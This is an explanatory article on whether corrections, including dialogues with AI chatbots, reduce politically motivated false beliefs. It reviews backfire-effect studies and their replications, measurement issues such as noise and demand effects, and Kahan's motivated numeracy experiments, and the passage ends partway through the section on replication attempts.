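# Do corrections from AI assistants change politically motivated false beliefs?

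## What politically motivated false beliefs are and how corrections are tested

A political misperception is a belief about a matter of fact that is false or that the best available evidence does not support. Many misperceptions are held mostly by members of the party that the claim favors. A correction is a statement that such a claim is false or misleading, with or without evidence. Most corrections have been static, meaning that every reader gets the same fact-check, warning label or list of facts. Chatbots built on large language models can instead hold a debunking dialogue, answering the person's own reasons for the belief. Researchers want to know whether someone corrected in this way moves toward the facts, away from them, or moves and later drifts back. Most of the terms and methods they use come from political science and are older than the chatbots.

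### Beliefs that suit a party

The definition covers both claims that are demonstrably false and claims that no convincing, systematic evidence supports. In *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2021) gives the claim that Osama bin Laden is still alive as an example of the first kind and the claim that vaccines cause autism as an example of the second. He includes unsupported claims because nobody can directly disprove a hidden conspiracy, so a strict test of falsity would leave conspiracy claims out. Deciding which claims are unsupported takes some judgement, since the evidence on diet and health, for example, is much weaker than the evidence on human-caused climate change. The definition excludes opinions. A correction can settle whether US troops found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but not whether the United States should have invaded in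 2003.

American troops found no arsenal of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the American government concluded that Saddam Hussein's regime had neither significant stocks nor an active programme. Yet in a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans and 51 percent of Republicans still believed that the troops had found the weapons. Nyhan's *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* cites this poll alongside another from 2015, in which 29 percent of Americans and 43 percent of Republicans said that Barack Obama, a Christian, was Muslim. In March 2018, 66 percent of Democrats endorsed the unsupported claim that Russia had tampered with vote tallies in the 2016 election, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

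Each of these is a congenial claim for one side, meaning one that favours the person's own party or group. Congenial claims can be true. In that same March 2018 poll, 82 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans accepted the US intelligence agencies' finding that Russia had created and spread fake news stories to help Donald Trump. Democrats were therefore the more accurate party on one question about Russia and the less accurate on another, and both answers favoured their party.

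It is harder to say how common misperceptions are overall, because no survey covers all of them. Pollsters ask about famous, contested claims, which are the most likely to split the parties. Many other misperceptions don't split them. In a December 2016 poll that Nyhan cites, 17 percent of Hillary Clinton's supporters and 15 percent of Trump's said that the US government had helped plan the attacks of September 11, 2001. Matthew Graham found that members of both parties confidently and wrongly believed that crime and the federal deficit had grown under Obama. All these figures describe American opinion several years ago, and some of the disputes now get less attention.

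### Motive, trust and news

The usual explanation for why false beliefs follow party lines is motivated reasoning, in which people use evidence to reach the conclusion they want rather than an accurate one. They accept welcome evidence quickly and look hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence. When the motive is to keep one's standing in a group, this is called identity-protective cognition. Motivated reasoning seems likely in politics, since most people care which side wins and face almost no consequences for being wrong about a statistic.

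But holding a false belief that suits one's politics does not show that the belief is politically motivated. Republicans and Democrats who watch different channels hear different claims, repeatedly, and repetition alone makes a statement feel truer. In an experiment by Fazio and colleagues, which Nyhan describes, undergraduates more often rated a sentence as true if they had seen it before, even a false one like "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". People also rely on sources they trust. When Swire and colleagues attributed claims to Trump, belief in them rose among his Republican supporters and fell among Democrats.

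A small invented calculation shows how far trust can go by itself. Anna and Ben both put the chance that some claim is true at 70 percent, and both read a newspaper fact-check that calls it false. Anna trusts the paper. She thinks it would run such a piece 80 percent of the time if the claim were false and 10 percent of the time if it were true. Ben thinks the paper attacks his side almost regardless, and his figures are 80 and 60. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies each reader's starting odds of 7 to 3 by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

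- Anna: 7/3 × 10/80 ≈ 0.29, which is a belief of about 23 percent.
- Ben: 7/3 × 60/80 = 1.75, which is a belief of about 64 percent.

Ben has barely changed his mind, and the arithmetic does not depend on what he would like to be true. Wishful thinking may have caused his distrust of the paper, but an experiment that records only the 23 and the 64 cannot show whether it did.

Nyhan calls the two processes "often observationally equivalent". *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, argues that the field's standard designs often fail to separate them. To separate them, a study must hold the information fixed and vary only the motive. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) try to do this by varying the order of information. A person following Bayes' rule ends up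 with the same belief whichever of two facts comes first. If the order makes a difference, one fact may have changed how the person wanted to read the other. Their first study randomises which party's endorsement of a ballot proposition participants see and when they see it.

Most correction experiments attempt nothing so delicate. They leave open where a belief came from and measure what a message does to it.

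### The correction experiment

In the standard design, participants first rate a claim, for instance from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). A computer then randomly assigns each participant to receive a correction or to join a comparison group, which gets nothing or reads something unrelated. Everyone then rates the claim again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the correction, even in traits nobody measured, such as stubbornness or trust in newspapers. If their later ratings differ by more than chance can explain, the correction caused the difference.

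Suppose the corrected group goes from 80 to 65 and the comparison group from 80 to 78. The treatment effect is the first change minus the second:

(65 − 80) − (78 − 80) = −15 − (−2) = −13

The correction lowered belief by 13 points, but without a comparison group the drop would have appeared to be 15. This kind of gap is typical of research that recruits believers, because some people who rate a claim at 80 believe it more at that moment than they usually do, and they give a lower rating when asked again, even without a correction. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the measure's standard deviation, which expresses how widely people's answers spread. The result, called Cohen's d, is 0.5 for a 13-point effect with a standard deviation of 26 points.

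Randomisation keeps the groups comparable only while people stay in the study. If the firmest believers get annoyed and quit halfway through the correction, the average belief in the false claim among those who remain will fall even though nobody has changed their mind.

A correction persuades when the corrected group ends up believing the falsehood less than it would have without the message, as in the example just given. It backfires when it makes people believe the falsehood more. If the corrected group rises from 80 to 86 while the comparison group slips to 78, the effect is plus 8. (A well-known 2010 paper by Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported backfire effects in two of its five experiments.) If both groups end at 78, the corrected group has ignored the message, which is resistance rather than backfire. Researchers can detect decay only by measuring belief again later. If the corrected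 group stands at 75 two months later and the comparison group is still at 78, the effect has shrunk from 13 points to 3.

Averages over everyone can hide a split between the parties, so researchers also run the comparison within each party. Suppose a correction takes one party from 70 to 55 and the other from 30 to 15, while the comparison groups do not change. Both parties are now 15 points closer to the truth, but the gap between them is still 40 points. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomised trials that this pattern, called parallel updating, is the normal response to political information. He gives an example about policy views in the Yale Alumni Magazine, where evidence that free school lunches reduce dropping out can make both supporters and opponents view the lunches more favourably, even though they still disagree.

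Parallel updating explains how a correction can work without ending polarisation. The size of the party gap is therefore a poor measure of success. If the first party in the example had gone only from 70 to 68, the gap would have widened to 53 points. Some reports would call that a backlash, even though both parties had moved toward the facts. As Ben's case shows, the first party's smaller movement would not prove that a motive was at work either.

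### Whether the answers mean what they appear to mean

Measures of belief rely on what people report, and people might not believe what they say. In expressive responding, they use a survey question to show support for their side. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Trump's in 2017 and asked which was larger. About 15 percent of Republicans picked the visibly smaller Trump crowd, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. Trolling is another problem when a rumour is outlandish. Lopez and Hillygus found that half or more of the people who appeared to believe that Senator Ted Cruz is the Zodiac killer either admitted to trolling or gave a string of unlikely answers to other questions.

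Some of the partisan gap on factual questions may be cheering, meaning that people give the answer that favours their party without believing it. Researchers test for this by paying for correct answers. Bullock and colleagues, and separately Prior, Sood and Khanna, found that small payments cut the gap by more than half. Nyhan warns that this doesn't prove people secretly knew better, because money can also make them think harder or guess differently. The effect is also smaller on live controversies, the disputes that matter most. When Peterson and Iyengar paid 50 cents per correct answer on these, about two-thirds of the gap remained. Berinsky offered a survey five minutes shorter to people who did not endorse certain rumours, including that Obama is Muslim, and belief did not fall. Across American experiments of every type, partisan gaps shrank by about a quarter on average.

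Even fewer people seem to endorse the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election only to cheer for their side. Graham and Yair (2022) tested this with appeals to honesty, bets on predictions based on the claim, and a list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it. Fahey (2022) also found that prompts for accuracy did not reduce endorsement of election-fraud claims among Republicans and independents. However, only about half of the believers in Graham and Yair's study were confident in the claim. The rest merely found it plausible, and would presumably be easier to persuade.

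Expressive answers can distort a correction experiment in either direction. People who endorse a claim only to support their side have no false belief to give up, which dilutes the measured effect. A correction might also embarrass them into answering sincerely, which would look like persuasion, or provoke them to answer 100 in defiance, which would look like backfire.

The other worry is demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and supply it. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated well-known political science experiments in five surveys with more than 12,000 people, telling some participants the hypothesis beforehand. This did not change the treatment effects. Adding a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis sometimes enlarged the effects among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace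 for small paid tasks, but never in samples from a commercial survey firm. The increase was 14 points in one Mechanical Turk experiment. In the paper's worst case, demand could inflate an average effect by 2 or 3 points, because people who were good at guessing hypotheses made up about 38 percent of the sample and showed effects about 6 points larger than others did. That 6-point difference could easily be chance.

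Other estimates are similar in size. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately pushed participants in 11 standard tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations, or a little over 3 points on the invented scale above. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also judge the likely impact to be limited. Subtracting that much would leave most of a 13-point effect but might eliminate a 3-point one.

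These figures may not carry over to AI dialogues. None of the experiments that Mummolo and Peterson repeated tested a factual correction, and participants' inattention helped protect the results, since many could not name the hypothesis even after reading it. After a chatbot has argued with them for several minutes, participants can hardly miss what the study is testing.

Asking the same question before and after a treatment appears to shrink the measured effect, even though it may hint at what the study is about. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on 13,163 American adults and randomised whether people answered the key question only at the end or at the start as well. The early question shrank treatment effects by about 20 percent (95 percent interval 11.5 to 28.5), possibly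 because people like to stay consistent with their earlier answers. It also cut the standard error, a measure of the statistical noise in an estimate, roughly in half, because each person's first answer serves as a baseline for the second. Those experiments measured policy views rather than belief in facts. If effects on beliefs shrink by the same proportion, a correction with a measured effect of 13 points in a before-and-after study would have had one of about 16 points in a study that asked only once.

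## Whether corrections make people believe falsehoods more strongly

Much of the worry that corrections backfire goes back to a few experiments on American undergraduates in 2005 and 2006. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested whether journalists could reduce misperceptions by checking politicians' claims within ordinary news stories. In two of the five experiments, conservatives who read the fact-check believed the false claim more than conservatives who did not. Poynter, a journalism institute, had drawn on this backfire effect in its own advice on correcting falsehoods, and it reported that Google Scholar listed 462 citations of the paper by late 2016 (Poynter, 2016). Much larger studies since then have mostly failed to find the effect.

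### The original experiments

The participants were students taking psychology courses at a Catholic university in the Midwest, 130 in autumn 2005 and 197 in spring 2006. Each read a mock news article containing a misleading statement from a politician, and a randomly chosen group also read a paragraph correcting it. Everyone then rated their agreement with the false claim on a five-point scale. Nyhan and Reifler measured belief only once, after the article, because they feared that people who had already given a rating would stick to it, which would hide any effect of the correction, whether it weakened or strengthened the belief.

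The 2005 article, presented as an Associated Press report, described George W. Bush warning at a campaign stop in Pennsylvania that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The correction added that, according to a new CIA report, Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons at the time of the invasion and no programme to make them. Students then rated a long statement that, just before the invasion, Iraq had an active weapons of mass destruction programme, the ability to produce such weapons and large stockpiles of them, "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" before American forces arrived.

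Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read the plain article agreed, compared with 64 percent of those who also read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22 percent without the correction and 13 percent with it. Four more experiments followed in 2006.

| Claim | Year | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons but hid or destroyed them | 2005 | Backfire among conservatives (32% to 64% agreement) |
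| Iraq had banned weapons | 2006 | Conservatives believed the claim less |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | 2006 | Backfire among conservatives (36% to 67% agreement) |
| Bush banned stem cell research | 2006 | Centrists and conservatives believed it less; no significant change among liberals |
| A planned gas pipeline motivated the war in Afghanistan | 2006 | No significant effect |

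For the second Iraq experiment, Nyhan and Reifler shortened the correction, replaced the campaign speech with one from 2005, and dropped the part of the question about hiding or destroying the weapons. The correction then worked on conservatives. It still seemed to fail on those who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but the sample included only eight right-of-centre people who gave that answer.

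The two backfire results also come from small groups. The 2005 experiment included 33 conservatives. If about half of them read each version, the 32-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 33 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large as measured. The tax-cut result, from 60 conservatives, is somewhat more certain, with a margin of about 25 points. Nyhan and Reifler's own regressions used every participant and gave stronger evidence that the correction's effect depended on ideology (p < 0.01 for Iraq, p < 0.05 for tax cuts).

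Their explanation is that people argue in their heads against unwelcome news. If they argue hard enough, they end up with more reasons for the old belief than they started with. Distrust of the media could also produce the result, although Nyhan and Reifler doubted this because readers who distrust a source should ignore it, as Ben nearly did in the earlier example. If Ben thought the newspaper would attack the claim 80 percent of the time when it was true and only 60 percent of the time when it was false, Bayes' rule would raise his belief from 70 percent to about 76. Guess and Coppock (2018) make the general point in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that Bayesian learning is compatible with backlash. Still, few people can distrust a newspaper that thoroughly, and attributing the 2006 articles to the *New York Times* or to Fox News made no detectable difference.

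### Attempts to find the effect again

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter expected to find cases where corrections backfire, making people believe falsehoods more strongly, when they began the largest search for them. They told Poynter that they had hoped to learn which issues caused this effect in liberals and which caused it in conservatives. They ran experiments at the height of the presidential primaries and picked the most controversial politicians and statements they could find. One statement was Hillary Clinton's remark about an "epidemic of gun violence", made after gun violence had fallen by half over two decades.

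Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) covers five experiments, 52 issues and more than 10,000 people. According to a summary on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. Wood and Porter found no backfire on any issue in any of these groups, and where a correction failed, people had ignored it.

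An early draft from 2016, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, did report one backfire, on Iraq's weapons. Wood told Poynter that it appeared with "a convoluted survey item" and disappeared with a simpler one. The published paper reports no backfires, which is compatible with the draft if the paper counts issues rather than question wordings, since people who got the simpler question about Iraq's weapons did not backfire.

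The wording probably matters because the long statement from 2005 combines several claims. A reader who accepts that investigators found nothing can still agree that Saddam hid the weapons, and may find that story more plausible on learning that nothing turned up. The 2005 correction also mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy known chemical stockpiles, which a hurried student could have matched to the words "hide or destroy". Nyhan and Reifler count the hiding story as a misperception because the best evidence contradicts it. Gaines and colleagues, in an earlier study of students' beliefs about the war, had called it an interpretation of the failure to find weapons. So some students who agreed with the long statement may have been explaining the correction away. That would still be a failure of the correction, but a different one from the failure most accounts of the backfire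 effect describe.

Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter in testing a correction of a statement Donald Trump made about crime. The correction reduced misperceptions among both Trump's supporters and his opponent's. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* and this joint study both used political statements by partisan speakers, the kind of material that had produced backfire in 2010.

A second claimed backfire came from a 2015 study in which Nyhan and Reifler used a nationally representative survey to correct the myth that the flu vaccine can give people the flu. The correction made people who were very worried about side effects less likely to say they intended to get vaccinated. This result concerned intentions, so it doesn't show that people believed a falsehood more strongly. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the study with the same methods and questions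 and found no backfire of any kind.

Guess and Coppock tested whether any evidence against a person's opinion, not just a correction, makes the person hold that opinion more strongly. About ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, they showed a national sample of 2,122 Americans invented research findings for or against gun control. Most of the effects were close to zero. The clearest effect was the opposite of a backlash, since evidence that gun laws do not work reduced support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. In a second experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a high minimum wage who saw two videos against it favoured a minimum about $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one video from each side.

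Guess and Coppock's third experiment revisited a classic 1979 study in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Students on both sides reported becoming more extreme. Guess and Coppock gave updated versions of the same materials to 686 people, a count corrected in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. People who read two reports that the death penalty deters crime rated their belief in deterrence about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people who read two reports against it. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the penalty. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates showed beliefs moving in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was close to zero.

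Such averages do not rule out a backlash among some people. A few may have moved against the evidence while more moved toward it, and researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the evidence. Guess and Coppock therefore tested whether answers varied more in the groups that saw evidence, as they should if some people moved against it. Answers did not vary more in the gun experiment, and the one apparent increase in the death-penalty experiment was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Answers did vary more in part of the minimum-wage experiment, which could mean backlash or only that some people were persuaded more than others.

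Nyhan accepted most of this in 2021. He wrote that journalists and researchers had wrongly taken his study to show that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive. The 2010 paper had concluded only that corrections may fail and "can sometimes increase" misperceptions in the group most likely to hold them. He now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and thinks misperceptions persist mainly for other reasons, such as that the effects of corrections fade and that people keep hearing messages from politicians on their own side.

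### How noisy answers imitate backfire

People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and this alone can look like backfire. Imagine a group whose real belief in some claim does not change at all. Each time they rate it from 0 to 100, the rating misses their real belief by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The change from the first rating to the second contains both errors. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the change is

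√(10² + 10²) = √200 ≈ 14 points.

A rise of 10 points is then about 0.7 standard deviations above zero, and about 24 percent of values in a normal distribution lie above that point. Nearly a quarter of the group would therefore seem to believe the claim at least 10 points more than before, even though nobody's belief has changed.

Suppose the same group then receives a correction that lowers everyone's real belief by 13 points. For someone's rating to rise by at least 10 points, the errors must add at least 23, or about 1.6 standard deviations. That happens to roughly 5 percent of people. A researcher who looked only at them could conclude that the correction had backfired, even though it had lowered their real belief too.

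Asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers reduces the problem. With four questions and independent errors, the error in each rating halves to 5 points, and the share of people who seem to rise by 10 or more points when their belief hasn't changed drops from 24 percent to about 8. If noise causes many of the published backfire effects, they should appear more often in studies that rely on a single question. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the literature in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and found backfire on 37 percent of single-question measures, compared with 8 percent of measures with several questions.

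Noise is especially misleading in subgroups chosen by their first answers. People who start very low tend to drift up the next time, and people who start very high tend to drift down, so researchers may wrongly attribute the change to a correction given in between. Few of the studies that measured belief before and after a correction had a comparison group that would have revealed this drift. The 2010 experiments measured belief only once, so drift cannot explain their results. Their weakness was that they relied on a single noisy question answered by a few dozen conservatives.

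Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested whether corrections strengthen false beliefs in two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans, reported in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. Some claims were politically charged, such as that unequal pay for the same job drives the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as that Marmite is mostly meat. One group read corrections right after their first ratings and the other group did not. In the first experiment, an average of 24 percent of uncorrected participants raised their rating of a given claim by two or more points, compared with 13 percent of corrected participants. No claim's rating rose significantly more often with a correction than without one in either experiment.

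Some of the rise in the uncorrected group came from repetition rather than noise, because seeing a claim before makes it feel slightly truer. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the uncorrected group's first ratings, which repetition could not have affected. The corrected group still believed the claims much less.

Corrections most often appeared to backfire, with belief rising afterward, on the claims that uncorrected people had rated least consistently (the correlations between consistency and apparent backfire were −0.61 and −0.73). Claims that people thought important or had believed strongly did not backfire more, although the theory of motivated backfire predicts that both would. People may rate a claim inconsistently without being careless, since many have no settled view on topics such as Marmite. The participants were ordinary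 online survey-takers, so the results are weaker evidence about committed conspiracy believers.

### The case for narrow conditions

Some researchers still think that corrections backfire when they threaten something a person cares about deeply. Porter himself suggested to Poynter that the Iraq War may have been unusually likely to provoke backfire. Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel tested a correction of Sarah Palin's false claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels". According to Sippitt's (2019) review for the fact-checking charity Full Fact, the study had 900 participants, and the correction backfired only among Palin supporters who knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they were the best equipped to argue against it.

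The effect of a correction may also depend on whether the false claim is general or specific. In *Political Attitudes and the Processing of Misinformation Corrections* (2019), Ecker and Ang used invented stories about misconduct by left-wing and right-wing politicians. Partisanship affected how people handled a retraction mainly when the story made a general assertion rather than describing a single event. A plausible explanation is that people can accept that one politician is innocent without changing their view of the party.

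*Confronting core issues* comes closer to testing the condition specified in the theory. The researchers asked participants which political issues they cared about most, then used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write arguments against each person's position. Attitudes became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. This is good evidence that abusive messages can backfire, but weaker evidence about corrections, because the study measured attitudes rather than belief in a factual claim. Later experiments in which chatbots calmly dispute false claims have found little backfire.

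Other researchers have proposed that corrections could backfire regardless of politics, because a correction usually repeats the falsehood and repetition might make it more believable, especially to people who had never heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports a small effect of this kind in a first experiment. But in general, people who saw a correction of an unfamiliar claim did not believe the claim more than people who had never seen it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated an earlier study in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had seemed to backfire. It used several questions for each measure and reports no such effect.

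The main objection to the view that corrections backfire under narrow conditions is that the proposed conditions differ from study to study. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2020 review lists backfire effects among people with the least favourable views of vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, knowledgeable Palin supporters, and right-wing participants who paid close attention. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will find one that moves the wrong way by chance, and it is seldom hard to think of a plausible reason afterwards. If a condition really causes backfire, the effect should recur when researchers specify that condition in advance. Haglin's repeat of the flu-vaccine study shows how easily such an effect can disappear. The angry messages in *Confronting core issues* are a better candidate for a real condition, because the researchers controlled the tone themselves.

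### How well corrections work, and on whom

Even if a correction doesn't backfire, it might do very little. Chan and Albarracín pooled 245 estimates from 75 studies of scientific misinformation and concluded that debunking had, on average, not succeeded. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.11, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Simmons objects to any such average in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), because it mixes well-designed studies with bad ones.

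Part of the dispute is about which comparisons belong in the average. Suppose belief in an invented claim is 30 among people who never heard it, 60 among people who heard it, and 45 among people who heard it and then read a correction. The correction's effect is a 15-point drop, but the misinformation that persists still keeps belief 15 points higher than if people had never heard the claim. Because these two differences have opposite signs, they average to zero, even though the correction undid half the damage. In their 2025 reply, Chan and Albarracín defend combining both kinds of estimate, with a statistical adjustment because both come from the same experiments. Even if they are right, the bottom of their interval is only a tiny average backfire. These estimates all concern science, where many false claims favour neither party.

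Walter and Murphy combined 65 studies with 23,604 participants and found that corrections had a moderate effect overall. PsyPost (2018) reports that the effect was weaker for political falsehoods than for those about health, particularly among well-educated partisans. Nyhan adds that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful results, may inflate such averages.

Corrections also tend to work less well on people whose politics the falsehood suits. In three of Nyhan and Reifler's five experiments, the correction worked best on readers who welcomed it. The stem cell correction, for example, had no significant effect on liberals, though it did not strengthen their false belief. Wood found no backfire in any case, but still described people as "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

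These differences may be larger than they look. People who like a false claim usually start out believing it more, so their ratings have more room to fall than those of opponents who already rate it near zero. If supporters' ratings still fall less, the limits of the scale are not the reason.

Even a correction that works can leave most of the disagreement in place. The decision researcher Annie Duke describes three experiments in which Republicans and Democrats read a false political tweet and then a correction from someone on their own side, someone on the other side or a neutral source. On average the corrections reduced belief in the tweets, but the readers' party influenced what they believed far more than the corrections did.

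## Whether group identity stops people from using evidence

Party can influence people far more than a correction does, possibly because their standing in a group depends on what they believe. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed this idea with several colleagues and called it cultural cognition. He argues that most people can understand evidence well enough, but that on a few divisive issues they use this ability to keep agreeing with their own side. If he is right, the best reasoners should be the most polarised, because they are the best at using evidence this way. Later experiments mostly support the claim that people read data more accurately when it favours their side, but not the claim about the best reasoners.

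### How a false belief can be useful

Kahan groups people by their values as well as by party. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues measured these values on two scales. The hierarchy scale measures views on social rank, for example whether society needs to reduce inequalities of wealth, race and sex. The individualism scale measures views on whether people should look after themselves without help or interference from society, and includes, for example, an item on whether government should limit people's choices for the common good.

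Kahan calls people who score high on both scales hierarchical individualists. They tend to value commerce and industry, so they have a reason to doubt any danger that would justify restricting those activities. People who score low on both scales are egalitarian communitarians. They tend to blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they find it easier to believe that those activities are dangerous. Neither group is especially partisan. The average member of each was an independent, with hierarchical individualists leaning Republican and egalitarian communitarians leaning Democratic.

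For values to lead to false beliefs, a factual question first has to become a badge of group membership, so that people can tell from someone's answer which side they are on. This is rare. Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. When it does happen, an ordinary person loses almost nothing by getting the answer wrong, since one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate. They can lose a lot more by disagreeing with friends and colleagues. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Both might lose the goodwill of people they depend on. Each is therefore better off interpreting the evidence as their group does, even though everyone suffers if whole groups get the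 facts wrong and governments adopt bad policies as a result.

This argument has a gap, because the refinery worker could avoid trouble by keeping quiet about any doubts, without believing anything false. Kahan and colleagues reply that the process is unconscious. They cite older research in which people sought out and accepted information that supported their values and their place in a group, without noticing. This is the identity-protective cognition defined earlier, and cultural cognition is the form of it that follows the two value scales.

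A more familiar explanation, which Kahan calls the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree with scientists because they know too little science or rely on gut feeling. If so, the gap between groups should shrink among people who know more and think harder. On Kahan's account, the gap should grow among these people, because they have just as much to lose by breaking with their group and are better at finding evidence for its position or explaining away evidence against it.

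### Science literacy and concern about climate change

The 2012 study tested these predictions in a survey of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and took tests of basic science and of numeracy, which is the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried (the correlations were −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy), although they should have been more worried if ignorance were the problem.

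Values mattered much more. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, compared with 7.4 among egalitarian communitarians. The gap was wider among people with higher test scores. As scores increased, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Ratings of the risk from nuclear power also diverged more at higher scores.

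The gap in concern between the groups is large, but it widens only slightly as test scores rise. A correlation of −0.12 means that test scores account for less than 2 percent of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. A survey like this also can't show why the gap widens. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely and hear more of their own side's arguments. They would then disagree more because they had different information, whether or not they wanted to protect their group identity. Kahan and colleagues offered their interpretation as provisional and called for experiments.

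### The skin cream and the gun ban

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) reports such an experiment, which Kahan ran in 2013 with Ellen Peters, Erica Cantrell Dawson and Paul Slovic. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and a table of invented data to interpret. In one version, they presented the data as results from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes.

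| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. The tempting answer is that the cream worked, because 223 is much the largest number in the table. It is larger than the 75 users who got worse and larger than the 107 people who improved without the cream. But far more people used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between proportions. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* sets out the arithmetic:

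- With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 ≈ 75 percent improved.
- Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 ≈ 84 percent improved.

People who used the cream did worse. In another version of the task, the experimenters swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed the cream working. In the other two versions, the rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. Swapping the headings again changed the correct answer. Each participant saw one version, chosen at random, so the correct answer suited the politics of some liberals and some conservatives but not of others.

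Overall, 59 percent of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Among those who got at least seven numeracy questions right, 75 percent read the skin cream table correctly, and political outlook made no meaningful difference. Only 57 percent of high scorers read the gun ban table correctly.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got seven answers right on the numeracy test with those who got three, to see who benefited from being good with numbers. The next table shows the high scorers' advantage on the gun-ban task in percentage points, with margins of error.

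| | Correct answer suits own side | Correct answer suits other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer supported their political side. As a result, the gap in correct answers between partisans whose side the data supported and those whose side it contradicted grew from 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy to 45 among those with high numeracy. That 20-point increase is the main evidence for motivated numeracy, the idea that people use mathematical skill selectively to defend their group's beliefs. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true increase could have been as small as 4 points.

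Kahan and colleagues think that people glanced at the table and stopped if they liked the answer it seemed to give. If they did not like it, they looked harder, but only those who were good with numbers could then find the right answer. This explanation fits the data better than the idea that people gave their party's answer without looking. If they had done that, people who were bad with numbers would have been right as often as people who were good with them whenever the correct answer suited them.

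To the researchers' surprise, people with average politics and average numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed the gun ban increasing crime than when it showed the ban reducing crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban to fail. If so, expectations affected how people read the table even when group loyalty was not involved.

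### Attempts to repeat the result

Most later studies have not found that numeracy widens the gap. In 2021 Persson and colleagues reported a replication with 3,000 participants, for which they had registered their plans in advance. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that this replication showed no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted ten earlier replication attempts by other teams. One, in Australia, reproduced the finding, six did not, and three, including Persson and colleagues' study, had mixed results.

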